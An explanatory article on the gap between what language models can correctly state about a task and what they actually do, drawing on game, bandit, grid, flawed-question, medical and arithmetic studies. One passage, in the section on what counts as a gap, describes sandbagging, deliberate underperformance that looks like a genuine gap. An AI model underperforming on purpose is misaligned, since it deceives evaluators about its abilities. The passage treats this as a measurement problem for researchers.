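# The gap between what language models can explain and what they can reliably do

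## What it means to know a task and not be able to do it

Large language models can often describe a task correctly and still fail to carry it out. In NetHack, a computer game in which the player descends through a dungeon, climbing the stairs on the first level takes the player out of the dungeon and ends the game. In *BALROG*, a collection of games for testing models, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what happens on those stairs. It answered correctly, but climbed them when it played the game.

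The knowledge-execution gap is how far a model's performance on a task falls short of what it correctly states about the task. Research papers mostly call it the knowing-doing gap. "Knowledge" here means correct statements and implies nothing about an inner life. Measuring the gap takes a knowledge test, in which the model states, explains or plans something, and an execution test, which scores the result of the model's own actions.

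### How a model comes to act

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, usually a short word or part of one. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces both the answer and the reasoning text that many current models write before it. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function without memory, so any earlier information it uses has to be in the text it receives now.

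A language model on its own only writes text. It becomes an agent when it works in a loop, taking an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action. This loop needs software, called the harness, to give the model tools, memory and instructions and to carry out its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues define this kind of agent as model plus harness. In the NetHack tests, the harness sent the model the rules, a list of commands and up to 16 recent observations. The model wrote a command such as "north" or "eat", and the harness passed it to the game and returned a description of the result. If the model wrote something that was not a legal command, the harness reported the error to the model and made a default move.

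The mistake on the stairs is less strange in a model than it would be in a person. A question about the stairs and a description of the current dungeon room are different inputs, and the model computes a separate output from each. Training makes the two outputs agree much of the time, but nothing in the procedure compares them. An execution test also measures the harness, not only the model. For example, an agent may walk back into a room it left twenty moves ago because the harness has dropped that room from its input.

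The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that a skill cannot be reduced to knowledge of facts. In his example, a clever chess player teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim, and the opponent can recite them all but still plays stupidly. Adding a fact about when each maxim applies would not help, because the opponent would then need to know how to apply that fact, and the same problem would recur with every further fact. Ryle added that stating rules is itself an activity, which people do well or badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's view was the received one until around 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the idea that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Some defenders of that idea reply to the chess example that the player must grasp the facts in a distinctively practical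 way. Critics suspect that this "practical way" is just the skill under another name. Measuring a gap in a language model does not require settling the dispute, since both sides can accept that reciting the right sentences does not guarantee a good performance.

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" comes from management research. In *The Knowing-Doing Gap*, Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) asked why companies fail to do what they know they should, and warned of a "smart talk trap" in which plans, meetings and presentations replace action.

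### What counts as a gap

A right answer followed by a wrong action shows that a model knows a task but cannot do it only if the same model produced both and both concern the same content. The tester must also establish the knowledge separately from the action, and the model must have had the means to act.

It is hard to match what a model is asked to what its action requires. To use the general fact that rotten food can kill a NetHack character, a player must also recognise that a particular piece of food is rotten. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons an agent may make a bad move: it may be wrong about its situation, favour the wrong outcome, or have the right information but not act on it. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, and asked it about the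 square it stood on. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway, even though it had just stated the information it needed to choose a better move. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that the failure happens but not how common it is.

Testers have two main ways of finding out what a model knows. Some ask it in a separate conversation, as Paglieri and colleagues did about the stairs. Others score the explanation the model writes alongside its action, which is closer to the decision but may also influence it. A separate question can give the answer away. All five questions in the NetHack questionnaire were about things a player should avoid, so a model that advised against everything would have reached the right conclusion every time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got the effects of rotten food wrong but still concluded that players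 should avoid it. Paglieri and colleagues graded the facts and the conclusion separately, which catches such cases. They also did not grade behaviour when the situation never came up in play.

A model that doesn't know something can fail in a game the same way as one that knows it but doesn't act on it. Like GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro left the dungeon by the stairs, but Gemini had also answered the question about the stairs wrongly. Someone who watched only the games could not have told the two failures apart.

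Missing information is a subtler source of confusion, because a model may be judged against a player that has more information. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while demand, ports and suppliers changed in ways the models could not directly observe. They measured the cost of bad decisions by comparing each model with a reference program. If that program could see the hidden changes, the model's shortfall would combine the effects of information it lacked with its failures to act on information it had. The program therefore receives the same weekly reports as the model. Its one advantage is that it has the exact probabilities with which the simulated world changes, while the model gets only a description in words. Four 2026 models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5) correctly named 84 to 88 percent of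 the hidden disruptions, but two of them still ran up higher costs than a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign.

Sometimes a model never gets to act. Google's Gemini models scored zero on one text adventure in *BALROG* because Google's own interface had flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe, so the score is not evidence about their skill. Refusal by the model itself is usually easy to spot, since the model declines in words. Deliberate underperformance, which safety researchers call sandbagging, is much harder to spot because it can leave the same record as a real gap between explaining and doing, with a right statement and a wrong action. Distinguishing sandbagging from a real gap takes more than counting right and wrong answers. It requires other evidence, such as whether the errors cluster where a poor result would serve one of the model's goals.

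### Counting statements and actions together

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 decisions to make. For each one, the tester asks the model which choice is right and separately records which choice it makes. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented data | Action right | Action wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement right | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Statement wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

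The model stated the right choice in 70 decisions but made a different choice in 20 of them. Those 20 decisions are the gap. The most useful single figure is the share of the 70 in which the model also made the right choice, which is 50 out of 70, or 71 percent.

Many evaluations report only the totals. In this example, the model is right in 70 percent of its statements and 70 percent of its actions, so the totals show no gap. The difference between the totals is the number of right statements followed by wrong actions minus the number of wrong statements followed by right actions, and here those numbers are equal. With totals of 70 and 70, the model could be right on both in anywhere from 40 to 70 decisions, so it could act correctly after anywhere from 57 to 100 percent of its right statements. The full table shows that it also acts correctly after 20 of its 30 wrong statements, or 67 percent.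 That is almost as often as after right ones, so a user can predict almost nothing about what the model will do from what it says.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models recognise which outside tools, such as a search engine or a database, a task requires. In the knowledge test, the model had to list the necessary tools without using any. In the execution test, it worked freely and the researchers recorded which tools it called. The 368 tasks in one set mixed parts that required a tool with parts the model could do alone. GPT-4o listed exactly the right tools for 5.7 percent of these tasks and called exactly the right tools for the same percentage. Each figure amounts to 21 tasks, but the model both listed and called the right tools on only three.

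The measured gap also depends on the scoring rule. When Li and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping sets of tools, GPT-4o scored 54 percent on listing the tools and 37 percent on calling them, a gap of 17 points on the same tasks. A model can also be marked wrong for calling an unnecessary tool and still finish the job. GPT-5.5 completed 85 percent of these mixed tasks but called exactly the right tools in only 15 percent.

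GPT-5.5 listed the right tools in 71 percent of the mixed tasks, compared with 5.7 percent for GPT-4o, but followed its own correct list about one time in five. Its errors on these tasks came mostly from failing to act on what it knew, whereas GPT-4o mostly didn't know which tools to use. GPT-5.5 still acted correctly more often than GPT-4o. The gap between knowing and doing can widen as a model improves, because the model has more correct knowledge that it can fail to use.

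The conclusion can also depend on whether the gap is calculated by subtraction or division. *PaperGuide* (2026) compares a specially trained model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, on a task where the model computes scores for three options and then picks one. The trained model reasoned correctly in 16.5 percent of steps and went on to choose correctly in 8.3 percent. For the general model, the figures were 13.7 and 5.7 percent. Subtraction gives gaps of 8.2 and 8.0 points, so the training seems not to have helped. Division gives 50 percent for the trained model and 42 percent for the general one, a clear improvement. Subtraction measures how often the model reasons correctly but chooses wrongly, while division measures how far a user can rely on a correct statement when the model makes one, which is usually what the user wants to know. Either calculation requires data from many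 decisions, and preferably repeated runs, because a model that picks its words partly by chance may act differently the next time.

### Doing well without explaining well

In 20 of the decisions in the invented table, the model said the wrong thing but did the right thing. Ryle noticed this reverse gap in people, observing that a sharp pupil may argue well without ever having heard of formal logic.

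In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) compared how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading language models of the time, produced answers with how well they picked the right answer from several candidates, and set both against human performance. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at producing answers but trailed them at picking. In a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose the correct summary every time when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. The researchers also questioned models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

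Those results come from older models and rest partly on West and colleagues' untested assumption that people can answer simple questions about texts they have written themselves. The pattern also appears in newer models. Li and colleagues found that, on tasks that required no tools, Gemini 3 Pro listed tools it did not need and then called none of them in 27 percent of cases. Some of that may be luck, since a model can easily be right by accident when the correct action is to call nothing. Still, a model that explains a task badly may be able to do it, so a tester who accepts only models with good explanations will reject some that can do the task.

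## Stating the right choice and then making another

The gap is easiest to see when a model works out the right choice in writing and then makes a different one in the same answer. Only a few lines separate the reasoning from the action, so the mismatch can't be explained by the model losing track of what it knows during a long task.

### Choosing a button

Researchers often study single decisions with a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. The player chooses among several buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average, which the player does not know. Pressing the button that has paid best so far brings in money now, but pressing an unfamiliar one may reveal one that pays more.

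The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule handles this trade-off by giving each button a score, and the player presses the button with the highest one. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / N), where t is the total number of presses so far, N is the number of presses of that button and ln is the natural logarithm. The bonus shrinks as N grows because the player learns more about the button with each press.

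Here is an invented game after 20 presses:

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| B | 5 | 0.4 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| C | 0 | none yet | no limit | no limit |

B ranks above A despite its lower average reward, because B's average is less certain after five presses than A's is after 15. C has never been pressed, so the formula divides by zero, and UCB treats the result as infinite. C is therefore the right choice, and a player who had followed UCB from the start would have tried it much earlier.

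In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, 64 problems of this kind. Each problem lasted 50 presses, for a total of 3,200 decisions. For every press, the model had to write down the UCB rule, compute each button's score and act on the scores. The researchers counted the reasoning as correct if the button the model scored highest also had the highest true score. They did not require exact numbers, because the model was poor at square roots and logarithms.

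They called it "optimal" to press the button with the highest score, and "greedy" to press the one with the highest score among those the model had already tried. In the invented game, C is optimal and B is greedy. A is neither under these definitions, though many people would call it the greedy choice because it has the best average.

The results, as percentages of all decisions, were:

| | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press | Total |
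|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Reasoning wrong | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The published description of these numbers is inconsistent. Schmied and colleagues put the share of correct reasoning at 87 percent in the main text and 89 percent in the appendix, while the top row adds up to 90.3. They also give two figures for the share of presses after correct reasoning that were greedy, 64 percent in the introduction and 58 percent elsewhere. The six cells add up to 100, apart from rounding, so each is a share of all decisions. Dividing 58.1 by 90.3 gives 64 percent, so the introduction is right. The same division shows that the model made the optimal press after 24 percent of its correct calculations, slightly more than the 21 percent given in the text. That is more often than after wrong calculations, when it did so 6 percent of the time, but it still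 means the model pressed something else after about three-quarters of its correct calculations.

The definition of "greedy" also narrows what the experiment measured. Once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best of all, and pressing it counts as optimal. Every greedy press must therefore have come while at least one button was untried, so most of the measured gap consists of a single mistake, passing over a button whose score is infinite. The reasoning is also easy at such moments, because the model needs no logarithms, only the convention that an untried button has an infinite score. A model that ignores one button for a whole game can repeat the same mistake dozens of times, so the 3,200 decisions are not 3,200 separate tests.

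One of the model's answers, which Schmied and colleagues print in full, shows where its reasoning went wrong. The model had pressed a blue button four times and a green one seven times. It scored blue at 1.17 and green at 1.47. By its own formula the scores should have been about 1.58 and 1.62, but it ranked the two correctly. It gave the untried buttons an infinite score, which made any of them a right choice, but added that it would explore them later. Then it wrote that green had the highest score, which contradicted the scores a few lines above, and pressed green. This counts as knowing without doing if the list of scores is taken as the model's knowledge, but not if its conclusion is, because the model pressed the button it had named as highest.

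Misunderstood instructions are an unlikely cause. In preliminary tests, the researchers told the model in strong terms to put untried buttons first and that an infinite score beats every other score, but the results stayed much the same.

The model also explored too little when it played without instructions to use UCB. It tried about 65 percent of the buttons when there were ten and about 45 percent when there were 20. It did not try more when the game was twice as long. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models also stopped exploring early. But when the ten options had numbers instead of colours, Gemma2 27B tried almost 90 percent of them, although the labels make no difference to the best strategy.

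In this experiment, the "optimal" choice is the one UCB selects, but following UCB does not always give the most reward. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, trying every button uses up much of the game, and the two larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB did. Greedy play can therefore sometimes work better, but the wrong choices in the table still count as errors because the model was told to follow UCB.

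### What training and extra text changed

Schmied and colleagues tried several remedies, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward and is adjusted to make the text and actions that led to high rewards more likely. They trained two smaller Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). The models learned only from their own reasoning text and the payouts it led to.

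After training, the 2B model tried about half of the ten buttons, up from 40 percent, and lost less reward. An extra reward for pressing each button the first time raised the share to 70 percent. In one comparison, however, the untrained 9B model did better over 50 presses than the trained one, possibly because exploring lowers reward early in a game and raises it only later.

The models played much better when they had more room to reason. By default, they could write up to 256 tokens (small pieces of text) before each press. Doubling that limit during training brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model, while limits of 16 or 64 tokens led to poor play. Without any reasoning text, the trained model barely matched an untrained model that could reason.

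Imitation worked even better. The researchers trained the 2B model to copy 32,000 games played by UCB, and its results came close to UCB's own, whether the examples included the calculations or only the presses. So in a task this simple, a model can learn the right behaviour without practising the explanation.

The simplest remedy was to start every game by pressing each button once, without changing the model. This produced large gains in models of all sizes. In their preprint, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) wrote that Gemma2 27B then came close to matching UCB, but the later version omits this sentence. Once every button has been tried, no press can count as greedy under their definition. The improvement confirms that neglect of untried buttons was the main problem, but it did not require the model to get better at acting on its calculations.

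The evidence that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowledge-execution gap is also indirect. The table of reasoning and presses comes from the 27B model, while the training results come from the 2B and 9B models, which struggled to compute UCB scores. Those smaller models explored more and earned more after training, but the experiment does not show that they followed their own correct statements more often.

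These models were all small when they were released and are now old. Their results show that a model can compute the right choice and then make another, but they give little indication of how often a 2026 model does so on the same problem. However, GPT-5.5's tendency to depart from its own correct lists of tools suggests that the failure has not disappeared.

### Answering a question the model can recognise as flawed

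The bandit instructions told the model to use what it had worked out. Users rarely give such an instruction. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, tested whether models use relevant knowledge without being prompted to. They asked roughly 100 students for science questions containing a natural error, such as a false premise, a contradiction or a missing condition. Two annotators checked each question, and the test consisted of 1,000 questions that both considered unanswerable as written.

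Four models received each question in three forms. The first only asked for an answer. The second also told the model to say so if a problem with the question prevented an answer. The third asked whether the question had such a problem, yes or no, and why. The table gives the percentage of questions in which the model pointed out the flaw.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a warning | Asked to judge |
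|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

One question described a deck with 543 club cards, of which Jake held 561 before returning 111. GPT-4 objected, when asked to judge the question, that Jake could not hold more club cards than the deck contained. But when asked to answer it, GPT-4 subtracted 561 from 543, added 111 and replied "93".

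Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model criticised a question when asked to judge it but answered the same question when asked to answer it. In about 35 percent of the pairs, GPT-4 went straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25 percent, it answered a sound part of the question and ignored the rest. In about 12 percent, it gave a seemingly helpful response when it should have objected.

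The right-hand column overstates the models' ability to recognize flawed questions. As with the NetHack questionnaire, a model that objected to everything would score 100 percent, because every question in the test was flawed. Requiring a reason makes blind guessing harder, but most questions can be faulted for something. Only a test that mixes flawed and sound questions can show whether a model can tell them apart.

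The left-hand column may also be too harsh, since answering a flawed question is not always a mistake. One item wrongly stated that quenching and tempering, two heat treatments for metal, are the same, then asked how enthalpy, a measure of energy, matters in metallurgy. GPT-4 answered the question, which is probably what the student wanted, though a good teacher would also have corrected the false statement. Another item asked how many bits represent one hexadecimal digit, with the choices 1, 2 and 8. A model correctly replied "4", but Ahn and colleagues list this as an error because the model did not point out that 4 was missing from the choices.

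Their remedy offers better evidence that the models had usable knowledge. For each of about 14,000 training questions, they collected two responses from Qwen2.5-72B, its ordinary answer and its judgement of the question. They put one marker before the answers and another before the judgements, then retrained Qwen on both. The retrained model begins every response with one of the markers, and so chooses whether to answer the question or judge it. When the question contained no warning, it pointed out the flaw in 67.8 percent of cases, up from 10.8 percent. The training material contained only things Qwen could already write when asked, so training mostly changed when it wrote them.

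A model could also score high here by objecting to everything. The retrained Qwen did not do this, since its scores on two sets of ordinary reasoning questions fell by only about one point or less. A second version, trained on GPT's responses instead, objected to none of 448 difficult science questions but to about 13 percent of 187 sound questions about cause and effect, so some of the gain in caution came with false alarms.

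### Beliefs, values and moves in a grid

Okcu and colleagues examined the internals of gpt-oss-20b to find out whether its bad moves in their grid came from wrong information, wrong preferences or a failure to act on the right ones. The model makes each move as a separate decision, given the full grid and whether it holds the key, but nothing about its earlier moves. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions.

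To estimate what the model "believes" about its situation, the researchers used its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They trained three probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the agent's location, the key and the state of the door from these numbers. Each probe is trained on activations paired with the correct answers and then has to work on situations that were not in its training data. Together, the probes assign a probability to each possible state of the grid, and these probabilities serve as the estimated belief.

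The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate which preferences would explain the model's choices. The method gives each state of the grid a value and assumes that moves towards higher values are more likely. It then adjusts the values to make the model's actual moves as probable as possible.

With a belief and a set of values, one can calculate how much worse a move was than it needed to be. Suppose, in another invented example, that the estimated belief puts the agent on square X with a probability of 70 percent and on square Y with 30 percent:

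| Move | Value if on X | Value if on Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Up | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

An agent that knew its square would go right from X and up from Y, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. If the real agent goes up, its expected value is 4.2 lower. It could have avoided 1.8 of that loss by going right, even with its uncertain belief, and Okcu and colleagues call this part the belief-action gap. The other 2.4 is lost because the agent doesn't know its square, and this amount is the value of perfect information.

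The belief-action gap averaged 0.467 when gpt-oss-20b had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first, so its moves fit its estimated beliefs and values better after reasoning. But the beliefs became vaguer. The probes read the agent's location less precisely after reasoning than before, which raised the value of perfect information from 0.214 to 0.314.

The researchers fitted separate values for moves with and without reasoning, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. The values also predicted the model's moves poorly. They were correct in 29 percent of new cases without reasoning and 45 percent with it, while guessing among the four directions would be correct in 25 percent. If the estimated values barely predict what a model does, a large gap may only mean that the values are wrong. The gap did shrink under several settings of the method, but all of them relied on the same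 kind of value estimate. The vaguer beliefs may also have another explanation. The grid was still in the model's input after it had reasoned, so the network could look up the location without storing it where the probes were reading.

A second experiment depends less on such estimates. In 1,276 decisions, the researchers cut off the reasoning text at up to 80 points per decision and made the model choose a move immediately, which showed which move it favoured at each point. The model gave its final move a probability of about 35 percent at the start and about 92 percent over the last quarter of the text. On average, the favourite changed six times before it settled, typically about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the model also clearly announced its final move in the text, and in all but one of these the favourite had settled before the announcement. But even when the final move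 had a probability above 90 percent, the favourite changed again in about 9 percent of cases.

While the model reasoned, the researchers also asked it six questions about its surroundings: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The model's favourite move changed 682 times in these decisions, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases (41 percent) all six answers were correct. It therefore often abandoned a good move while it had an accurate picture of the squares around it. Some of the 66 may still be failures of planning, because finding a route to the goal takes more than knowing the neighbouring squares.

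The reasoning text had a strong effect on the choice. Okcu and colleagues took reasoning from one decision and placed it after the grid of another. The model then gave the move that fitted this reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 percent, compared with 13 to 17 percent for the move it had made in the original situation. Adding a single sentence claiming that the second-best move was correct changed the choice in every case where the model had given its eventual move less than 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where it had given that move 95 percent or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice about one time in ten. Gemma's bandit answer fits this pattern, because its press followed the sentence that named green.

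Models can also fail to act on what they infer about other people. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* describes a test, set in cooperative and competitive situations, in which models work out what others believe or want and then choose actions that do not fit. The proposed remedy again relies on written reasoning, by making the model analyse the other side's state of mind before it decides.

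### Reading a medical warning from the activations

A probe can make the gap look larger than it is. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 short medical cases and asked what should happen next. Doctors had classed 144 of them as hazards, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and 256 as harmless. A program searched the model's answers for words that signal urgency and found them for 65 of the hazards, a detection rate of 45.1 percent. A probe of the same model's activations told hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

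The two figures measure different things. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. It measures how well the probe ranks cases, whatever the threshold for flagging them. The detection rate depends on that threshold, and flagging every case would raise it to 100 percent. A system could rank every hazard above every harmless case, for an AUROC of 100 percent, and still catch only 45 percent of hazards because its threshold is too high.

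The published counts allow a fairer comparison. For a yes-or-no output, AUROC equals the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm. Qwen raised no alarm in 216 of the 256 harmless cases, or 84.4 percent. Averaging that with its detection rate of 45.1 percent gives an AUROC of 64.8 percent, which reduces the probe's lead from 53 points to 33. Even this comparison may favor the probe, because it could give each case a graded score while the model's answer counted only as an alarm or no alarm.

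The word search also caused errors. It looked for phrases that addressed the patient directly, so it missed the model's frequent advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the detection rate on the same answers rose from 45.1 to 72.9 percent. About half of the published difference therefore came from how the researchers had searched the answers.

The probe, too, had an advantage unrelated to medicine. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients' records. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were doctor-written, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that simply labelled every doctor-written case a hazard would reach an AUROC of about 83 percent without any medical knowledge. The probe did much better than that, so it must have picked up more than the source of each case. Testing it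 on the doctor-written cases alone would show how well it detects hazards when the source gives no clue.

### Present in the network, but in use?

Even a flawless probe shows only that a simple classifier can extract a piece of information from the activations, not that the rest of the network does so too. The researcher trains the probe on the right answers, so it learns whatever pattern goes with them, including patterns that don't affect the model's output. Much of the information also comes straight from the input. If a message mentions chest pain, the activations will contain some trace of those words whatever the model goes on to write.

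In a separate grid of four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the model's activations and its actual moves, and predicted 45 percent of the moves. When they replaced the actual moves with the best ones and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 96 percent. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the best move. But the best move follows from the layout of the grid, which the activations reflect, so the solution may have come from the fitted values rather than from the model.

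To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well how decided the model was from the activations at one place in the network. They then altered those activations to push the model towards a particular move. The model made that move in 3.6 percent of trials, as often as after a random alteration of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked better, but produced that decision's move in only 21 percent of cases.

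Basu and colleagues had similar trouble using their findings to improve medical answers. They identified 3,695 patterns of activation that differed between hazards and harmless cases. They set the 20 most relevant to levels typical of hazards the model had detected, but its output did not change. In a second model, built around named medical concepts, changing the concepts related to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts worked about as well. Their best method pushed Qwen's activations in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones, which corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Both counts cover only hazards, so a push that made the model more likely to flag any case, harmless or not, would also have scored well.

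Failed edits do not prove that the network leaves the information unused. A network may hold the same information in several places, so changing one has no effect, or the researchers may have changed a pattern that only accompanies the one the network uses. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that the edits they tried gave them little control.

Probes can also miss information that a model can use. In 15 decisions, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered every question about whether a neighbouring square was blocked, while probes got between 73 and 100 percent right, depending on the direction. Direct questions can mislead too, because the model may work out an answer when asked that it hadn't worked out when it chose its move.

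### Why the action departs from the statement

One explanation is that language models learn habits from their training, which consists mostly of predicting text that people wrote. In that text, a word problem is almost always followed by a solution, while a request for criticism is followed by criticism. A model that has learned both habits will calculate in one case and object in the other, even when the problem is the same. GPT-4's answer about Jake's cards fits this explanation, and so does the fact that a small model easily learned good bandit play from examples. However, almost any mistake could reflect some habit of human writing, so the explanation is hard to refute unless someone names the habit before running the test.

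Ahn and colleagues go further and blame token-by-token generation, which they think mixes choosing what to do with writing the answer. Their own remedy counts against the strong form of this claim, because the retrained Qwen still writes one token at a time and only adds a marker at the start. Token-by-token generation therefore does not prevent a model from checking a question first, and what the model has learned to write first matters a great deal.

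Models may also make the wrong choice because they favour whichever option has appeared most often. Schmied and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma models records of past button presses in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2B model chose the most frequent button in 96 percent of cases, even though another had given higher rewards. The 27B model did so in only 14 percent. Repetition therefore explains much of the smallest model's behaviour, but not the 27B model's gap between stating the right choice and making it, since that model tended to choose buttons that had given high rewards. Reinforcement learning cut the 2B model's preference for the frequent button from 70 to 35 percent after short repetitions, but the preference remained strong after long ones.

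The model gpt-oss-20b also had default preferences. In decisions where it eventually moved right, it gave "right" a probability of 66 percent before writing any reasoning. In decisions where it eventually moved up or down, it initially gave the move it would choose a probability of 14 percent. It also settled on moves to the right earliest and moves down latest. Reasoning therefore had to overcome a starting preference in some decisions and only confirm it in others, which may partly explain why a model's actions come closer to what it can state when it writes more reasoning.

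The remaining explanation is that the information is available but the model does not use it. The probes support this only weakly. The models' text is stronger evidence, because Gemma wrote down the infinite scores before passing over them, and Qwen became far better at objecting to flawed questions after training on only its own responses. But "unused information" describes the failure more than it explains it, and the cause may differ between tasks. Qwen had to learn when to raise an objection it could already formulate, whereas Gemma had already raised the relevant point and went wrong when comparing an infinite score with 1.47.

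## Carrying out a procedure the model can explain

A model can explain long multiplication in the same few sentences whatever the numbers are. To carry it out, the model has to produce new numbers at every step, get each one exactly right and still have it when a later step needs it. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to multiply 62 by 79 in a layout that spelled out the method. In single steps, the calculation is:

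| Calculation | Value to keep |
|---|---|
| 9 × 2 = 18 | write 8, carry 1 |
| 9 × 6 = 54, plus the carried 1 = 55 | first partial product: 558 |
| 7 × 2 = 14 | write 4, carry 1 |
| 7 × 6 = 42, plus the carried 1 = 43 | second partial product: 4340 (434 with a zero added) |
| 558 + 4340 | answer: 4898 |

Qwen wrote both partial products correctly but made a mistake in the easiest step, adding them, and gave 4858 instead of 4898. The wrong digit is in the tens column, where 5 and 4 make 9, and the addition requires no carrying. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct sum.

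Once a model has written down an intermediate number, that number is part of its input and later steps can use it. A model that answers immediately has to work out all the intermediate numbers inside the network before it writes the first digit of its answer.

### Right in the explanation, wrong in the answer

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked two models whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and brought up software version numbers. Yet both models correctly explained that to compare decimals, you line up the decimal points and then compare digit by digit. In its worked example, Claude compared the same two numbers and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

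Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", after neurological conditions in which parts of the brain fail to coordinate. Zhang argues that a model's internal representation of a number mixes all the contexts in which the number appeared in training. Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Zhang also argues that the network cannot multiply exactly and instead stores patterns of earlier answers, and that training on text prediction never connects explaining a method with carrying it out.

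To show that explaining and calculating are separate inside the network, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: as instructions, as equations and as short stories that included the result. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of the instructions were separate from those of the equations and stories. This is weak evidence for a split, because the equations and stories both state a result while the instructions describe steps, and that difference in content could by itself explain the separation. Distance between two representations also does not show that one cannot influence the other.

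Claude's worked example is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because the model carried out the comparison correctly in the middle of an explanation. The two answers differed in the kind of text the model was writing, which fits the idea that models learn different habits for different kinds of request.

### How much of the limit is architectural?

Zhang argues that the limit lies in the architecture and that scale, training data and prompting will not remove it. Part of the argument is a mathematical proof that the feed-forward layers, which do much of the network's computation, can compute only functions made of straight pieces and so cannot multiply exactly. But Zhang grants that these layers can approximate multiplication as closely as one likes over a limited range. A model can answer correctly from an approximation as long as it gives the right digits the highest probability, and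 an estimate off by less than 0.5 is enough to identify a whole number. The proof therefore does not rule out correct answers to ordinary problems.

Newer models do get many of them right without writing any steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications this way, but that five-digit ones are still too hard for frontier models. So there is a limit to what models can do without writing steps, but it is higher than Zhang's examples suggest.

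In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how well models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro add two numbers when asked for just the sum. The numbers had one to 100 digits, with 100 pairs for each length. Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

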